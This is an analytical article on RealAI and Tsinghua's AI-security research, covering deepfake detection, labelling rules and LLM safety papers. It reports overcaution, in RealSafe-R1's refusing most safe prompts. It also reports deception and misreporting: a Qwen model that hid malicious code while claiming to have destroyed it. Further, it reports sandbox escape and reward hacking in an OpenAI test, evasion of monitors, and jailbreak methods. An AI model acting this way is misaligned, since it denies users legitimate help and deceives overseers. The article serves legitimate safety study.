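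RealAI told Sixth Tone that RealBelieve was the first real-time AI detection tool released in China. TMTPost's *China's RealAI Launches World's First Real-Time AI Content Detection Tool* called it the first in the world. That is doubtful, since Intel announced a real-time version of FakeCatcher in November 2022. RealBelieve may have been the first consumer browser plug-in of its kind, but neither report offers evidence even for that.

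Neither gives an accuracy figure. RealAI claimed that the tool could flag content that was "over 90% AI-generated" within milliseconds. The 90% refers to how much of the content is artificial, not how often the tool is right. It also points to a weakness, because Xiao Yanghua, a computer scientist at Fudan University, told Sixth Tone that criminals increasingly mix human and AI-generated material to escape detection. Xiao welcomed the gain in speed but expected detection to bring only temporary relief and thought a lasting solution required regulation.

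A single theft may account for most of the rise in RealAI's figures for AI fraud losses, which went from 16.7 million yuan in 2023 to 185.7 million yuan in roughly the first half of 2024. Sixth Tone also mentions a Hong Kong case that cost over $25 million, or about 180 million yuan. If RealAI counted it, that case makes up nearly the whole 2024 total.

The number of clients is uncertain too. In *AI Technology Provider RealAI Completes New Round of Strategic Financing*, Notrice (2024) reported over 300 clients in April 2024, including ministries and banks. Two months later, Tian told TMTPost that RealAI had over 100. The two sources may have counted different things, and neither figure shows how many clients bought security testing.

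In July 2026 RealAI completed two further funding rounds, B1 and B2, together worth several hundred million yuan. The investors include a digital-trade fund of the state-owned China Merchants Group and a seed fund for Tsinghua alumni. According to 投中网, most of the money will go into secure large-model systems. The company's security testing has also moved toward large models. *这个团队给AI大模型装“护栏”* ("This Team Puts 'Guardrails' on Large AI Models"; Beijing Youth Daily, 2026) describes a RealAI model that attacks other companies' large models to test them.

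### Vidu and the question of interests

Zhu's other company, ShengShu, makes detection harder because its product, Vidu, generates video. Tsinghua PBCSF credits Zhu with leading the team that developed Vidu. ShengShu and Tsinghua unveiled it in April 2024, about two months before RealBelieve appeared. Xiao blamed Sora for the new threat, but by then Vidu was already a rival to Sora.

Better generators give people more reason to buy detectors, so someone with a stake in both could profit from both, and might prefer detection to strict limits on generators. This possible conflict of interest matters even if everyone acts in good faith, because Zhu's opinion as a scientist on such limits carries weight. Readers would not learn of it from the Tsinghua PBCSF profile, which mentions Vidu but neither company.

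But making forgeries does help with detecting them. Wei and colleagues describe a University of California detector for faces altered in Photoshop. Its developers automatically altered real photographs and trained a network on both versions. ShengShu could likewise give RealAI many videos from each new version of Vidu before its release, so that RealAI can train its detector on them. RealAI already combines the two skills. In a job notice, RealAI (2025) sought computer-vision engineers to work on both generating and detecting AI content.

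This argument would be stronger with evidence that ShengShu shares its videos and with published results for RealAI's detectors on Vidu, but neither seems to be public. Vidu videos would also be less useful for detecting videos from competitors' generators, which leave different traces. Zhu is not known to have replied to the concern about his interests.

Labels are an alternative to detection, since they identify AI content at the source. China's internet regulator proposed requiring labels on synthetic posts and news in a draft that the 2020 framework cites. The current rules, the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, took effect on 1 September 2025. They require a label that people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. In 2023, Xiao argued that labelling would help the market for virtual humans rather than reduce their commercial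 value.

These duties apply to ShengShu as the provider of Vidu. However, a provider may supply a copy without the visible label if the user asks for one and accepts responsibility for labelling it, as long as the provider keeps a record for at least six months. Hidden labels can also disappear when somebody records the screen. An outside test could measure how consistently ShengShu labels Vidu's videos and how many of the labels survive reposting.

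The rules are good for RealAI's business. Platforms must check uploads for hidden labels and mark content as suspected AI material if they find other signs of AI generation. They need a detector to find those signs in an unlabelled video.

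## From image classifiers to large-model security

As RealAI moved its security testing towards large models, so did Zhu's research group. Dong Yinpeng, now an assistant professor at Tsinghua's College of AI, described the change in an interview with the technology outlet DeepTech, *对话清华董胤蓬* (2026) ("A Conversation with Tsinghua's Dong Yinpeng"). From 2017 to about 2020, he and his colleagues worked on the theory of adversarial examples. They spent the next two years attacking and repairing real face-recognition and self-driving systems. When chatbots became popular, they began studying large models and whether their output was harmful. Since 2025 they have increasingly studied agents, models that can use tools and carry out tasks on their own.

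Dong did not expect large models to be much more robust than small ones, because they still learn statistical patterns from data. The group's attacks worked on commercial image-and-text models, and Dong says OpenAI later used the attacks to test its o1 model.

In text, however, an attacker can't change a word slightly the way they can brighten a pixel, so they have to search among separate words instead of smoothly following a gradient. It is also harder to say what counts as a small change, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a single altered pixel is hard to notice.

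An image classifier can only give a wrong label, but a chatbot can give someone instructions for a crime. Developers try to prevent this with safety alignment, which trains a model to decline harmful requests while staying useful. A prompt that gets around this training is called a *jailbreak*. Unlike an adversarial image, it doesn't have to look harmless to a person.

### What Zhu has said

Much less material is available from Zhu himself than from Dong. No transcript or recording of Zhu's talks or interviews on large-model security between 2023 and 2026 is easy to find, including from the 2026 finance forum. It is unclear whether he spoke at WAIC in 2025 or 2026, or at Tsinghua's AI safety symposium in July 2026.

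His papers are a better guide, although a paper with ten or more authors shows only what Zhu is willing to endorse, which may not be what worries him most. Two of them, MultiTrust and STAIR, deal with users who try to get harmful output from a model, and with models that give wrong or biased answers or mishandle private information. STAIR proposes training a model to reason about risks before it answers. Neither paper is about a model escaping human control.

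### MultiTrust: testing models that see

*MultiTrust* (2024) did for image-and-text models what the group's 2020 benchmark had done for image classifiers. It has 32 tasks in five areas, which its 2025 successor, MultiTrust-X, defines in *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025):

- **Truthfulness** is about errors in what the model tells people, whether they come from its own limits or from misleading input.
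- **Robustness** is about staying consistent when the input is unusual or when an attacker has altered it.
- **Safety** is about avoiding toxic or otherwise harmful responses.
- **Fairness** is about not putting any group of users at a disadvantage.
- **Privacy** is about noticing personal information and protecting it from people with no right to it.

Some tasks test risks that come from pictures, such as misleading images. Others add an irrelevant picture to a task that needs only text, to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Models disclosed private information more readily and showed more bias when the irrelevant picture was present. Developers who add vision to a chatbot that has already passed its safety tests therefore have to run the text tests again.

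The group tested 21 models. According to the summary in *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), open-source models had improved in general ability but still lagged behind proprietary ones in trustworthiness. All 21 models are now old, so that ranking is out of date. The newer MultiTrust-X keeps the five areas and also tests remedies. Few of the remedies improved trustworthiness overall, and many made the models less useful.

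### STAIR: reasoning before refusing

Dong calls this loss of usefulness the "alignment tax" and says that he and his colleagues developed STAIR to reduce it. *STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the problem to the way models learn to refuse. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to begin its answer to an alarming request, reflexively, with an apology. If a jailbreak gets the model past those first words, the model usually complies. STAIR instead makes the model work through the request before answering. Zhu is a corresponding author, and the paper lists RealAI as one of his affiliations, which is firmer evidence of his tie to the company than an encyclopedia entry.

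Training starts from an ordinary chatbot, either Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters or Qwen 2 with 7 billion, and has two main stages.

In the first, GPT-4o rewrites answers to 20,000 prompts as a series of titled reasoning steps followed by a final answer. Half the prompts concern safety and half general helpfulness. The chatbot learns to imitate the format.

In the second stage the model generates its own training data. For each prompt it tries several possible first steps, then several continuations of those, and so builds a tree of partial answers. When a branch reaches a final answer, the model rates that answer for helpfulness, H, and safety, S, each between −1 and 1. The reward is

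R = S·H + 2S

This equals S × (H + 2). Since H + 2 is never below 1, a safe answer always gets a positive reward and an unsafe one always gets a negative reward. If somebody asks for help with a crime, detailed instructions with S = −1 and H = 0.9 get −2.9, while vague, useless instructions with S = −1 and H = −0.5 get −1.5. An unsafe answer therefore gets a lower reward the more it helps. A refusal with S = 1 and H = −0.5 gets +1.5. If the request is harmless, a good answer with S = 1 and H = 0.9 gets +2.9, so answering is rewarded more than refusing.

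These rewards pass back up the tree, which gives each reasoning step a value. The developers then take pairs of steps that follow the same beginning and train the model to prefer the better one. They do this for three rounds, each with 5,000 safety prompts and 5,000 helpfulness prompts, and add some jailbreaks in the last two.

The developers also use the search trees to train a separate scoring model, which can compare several draft answers while the chatbot is in use and pick the best.

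On StrongReject, a test made up of harmful requests, the Llama version scored 0.88 out of 1 against two kinds of jailbreak, compared with 0.73 for the best competing method. Choosing among several drafts raised the score to 0.94, about the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.5. Helpfulness also improved. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the win rate rose by 13.11 percentage points for Llama and 6.25 for Qwen.

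So there was no alignment tax on these tests. But half of the training prompts were meant to improve helpfulness, and some of the gain probably comes from them. Dong also concedes that a model is slower when it reasons before answering. Another weakness is that the model grades its own answers. If it doesn't recognise a kind of harm, it will give the harmful answer a good safety rating, and the training will reinforce that answer.

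### Does reasoning make a model safer?

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a test of the idea because it reasons at length before answering. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, comparable to a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and better with an additional risk-control system. It also acknowledged that better reasoning can make a dangerous plan more workable. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier model without the reasoning training.

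This doesn't contradict STAIR, which trains a model to reason specifically about safety. R1's reasoning often identified a risk, but R1 went ahead anyway. *RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants to hold a large event without the police finding out. R1's reasoning mentioned that this might be illegal, but its answer still gave the advice.

RealSafe-R1 is their attempt to make R1's smaller versions act on such warnings. Its authors include Dong and others at Tsinghua and RealAI, but not Zhu. The method is much simpler than STAIR's. They collected harmful prompts, a third of them jailbreaks, and instructed R1 to refuse whenever its reasoning revealed a clear risk. They discarded every response without an explicit refusal and trained the smaller models on the remaining 15,000 examples in a single pass.

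The table gives scores before and after this training for three of the five sizes, in billions of parameters (B).

| Test | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance, plain requests (0 is best, 1 is worst) | 0.44 → 0.00 | 0.30 → 0.00 | 0.25 → 0.00 |
| Harmful compliance, PAIR jailbreaks | 0.61 → 0.11 | 0.72 → 0.15 | 0.73 → 0.27 |
| Harmful compliance, PAP jailbreaks | 0.58 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.07 | 0.61 → 0.10 |
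| Unsafe XSTest prompts refused | 35.5% → 98.0% | 24.5% → 87.0% | 26.5% → 81.0% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 8.4% → 88.8% | 4.8% → 23.6% | 4.8% → 18.8% |
| Average of five general tests | 55.7 → 56.0 | 66.4 → 68.7 | 69.7 → 70.3 |

Safety improved greatly, and the models kept most of their reasoning ability. The average across the five general tests hardly changed, but it includes TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness on which scores rose at every model size. Without TruthfulQA, the average for mathematics, science and programming fell by about one point for the 7B and 32B models. Programming scores fell at all five sizes, by less than four points in each case.

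### The price in usefulness

The results for safe prompts are a bigger problem. The paper mentions "a slight increase in refusals on safe inputs", but the 7B model's refusals rose from 21 to 222 of the 250 safe prompts. XSTest is a hard test of this because its safe prompts are designed to sound dangerous, such as one that asks how to "kill" a computer process. The refusal rate for everyday questions should be much lower, but a model that refuses nearly nine in ten of these prompts has learned to react to alarming words.

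The gap between the two refusal rates shows how well a model distinguishes dangerous requests from harmless ones. For the 32B model, the gap grew from 22 percentage points to 62, so it learned to tell them apart better. For the 7B model, the gap shrank from 27 points to 9, and the model became safer almost entirely by refusing more requests of both kinds.

The training data are a likely reason. All 15,000 prompts called for a refusal, so the data had no examples in which an alarming phrase should get a normal answer. STAIR's data included thousands of ordinary requests, and adding some to RealSafe-R1's data would be an easy experiment.

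Companies face the same trade-off when they put a filter around a model instead of retraining it. Dong discussed Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with a detector that sends requests on sensitive subjects to a less capable fallback. He called this a compromise with obvious limits. The detector catches ordinary questions about algorithms or biology, and some people still find ways past it. He sees the central difficulty for commercial models as the lack of a clear line between safety and capability. A student and somebody planning an attack can use the same words to ask how a virus spreads.

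### Attacks outside the training data

RealSafe-R1 reduced harmful compliance with plain requests to zero, but PAIR jailbreaks still scored 0.27 against the 32B model. The training therefore only partly protects against disguised requests, and it protects the largest model less well than the smaller ones.

Even these figures may be optimistic. STAIR and RealSafe-R1 both included jailbreaks from a public collection in their training data, so the models had already seen some disguised requests. PAIR and PAP also predate both defences and were not designed to defeat a model that reasons about safety. HGD and ADP, the group's image defences, looked strong until other researchers built attacks specifically for them. A comparable attack on STAIR or RealSafe-R1 would target the model's reasoning, for example by supplying a plausible argument that the request is harmless. When the RealSafe-R1 team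 gave R1 a written safety policy, the model sometimes got around it without an attacker's help by assigning a dangerous request to a more lenient category.

Attacks on language models also transfer from one model to another. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* describes jailbreaks that worked on R1 and also on safety-trained models from Google and Meta. Because RealSafe-R1's weights are public, anyone can retrain the model to remove its refusals. DeepSeek gives the same warning about R1.

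According to Dong's page at Tsinghua University, STAIR achieved "state-of-the-art security levels in commercial models" and was used in the safety alignment of DeepSeek-R1. The second claim probably refers to RealSafe-R1, which used STAIR's way of selecting prompts, and not to DeepSeek's own R1, which came out about two weeks before STAIR.

### From misuse to deception

Dong's interests have since moved beyond jailbreaks. In July 2026 he gave a talk on frontier risks at a workshop during ICML. In DeepTech's summary of his message, the main problem has widened from people using AI to carry out attacks to include AI that is learning to deceive people. Dong was more cautious in the interview, saying that frontier models show no sign of complete loss of control yet, but that deception and what he called the beginnings of self-awareness are early phenomena worth studying. By "loss of control"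 he means that neither people nor monitoring systems can restrain what a model does, and that control is very hard to regain.

Zhu is not known to have said anything comparable. His 2022 Microsoft abstract and STAIR deal with dangers from outside, where somebody alters a picture or disguises a request and the model fails. Dong now also studies cases in which the model itself is the source of the danger and no attacker is involved. So little of what Zhu has said since 2022 is on record that this difference does not show that he disagrees with Dong.

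Dong's laboratory has tried to measure the new risk. 机器之心 (2026), a Chinese technology outlet, described the work in *AI失控能否被提前观测？* ("Can AI Loss of Control Be Observed in Advance?"). The researchers gave 13 models 29 short tasks and calculated three scores: M for motives that depart from what people intended, C for the capability to do harm, and E for evading monitoring. They multiply the three:

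LoC = M × C × E

A model that scores 0.5 on each gets 0.125. If better monitoring cuts E to 0.1, the result falls to 0.025, however capable the model is. The 13 models scored between 0.06 and 0.17, and the more capable ones did not always score higher.

The researchers then ran the models through 400 longer cases. A model failed a case only if it both reached a dangerous goal and got past a monitoring agent. In one scenario, a Qwen model was supposed to destroy a sample of malicious code, but it kept a hidden copy and reported that the sample was gone. Across the 13 models, the LoC score had a correlation of 0.84 with the failure rate.

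That is a promising result for a test that takes few resources, but it rests on only 13 models, several of them closely related. The standard confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. When the researchers compared individual scenarios instead of whole models, the correlation dropped to 0.57. Some agreement was also to be expected, because getting past a monitor counts towards both the score and the definition of failure.

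An incident that OpenAI disclosed the same month shows a possible gap in the framework's list of motives. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment and took the test's answers from the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had relaxed the models' refusals for the test. Dong explained the breakout as *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by means its developers never intended. The framework lists five motives (curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias in favour of AI, and flattery), none of which is simply the pursuit of a high score.
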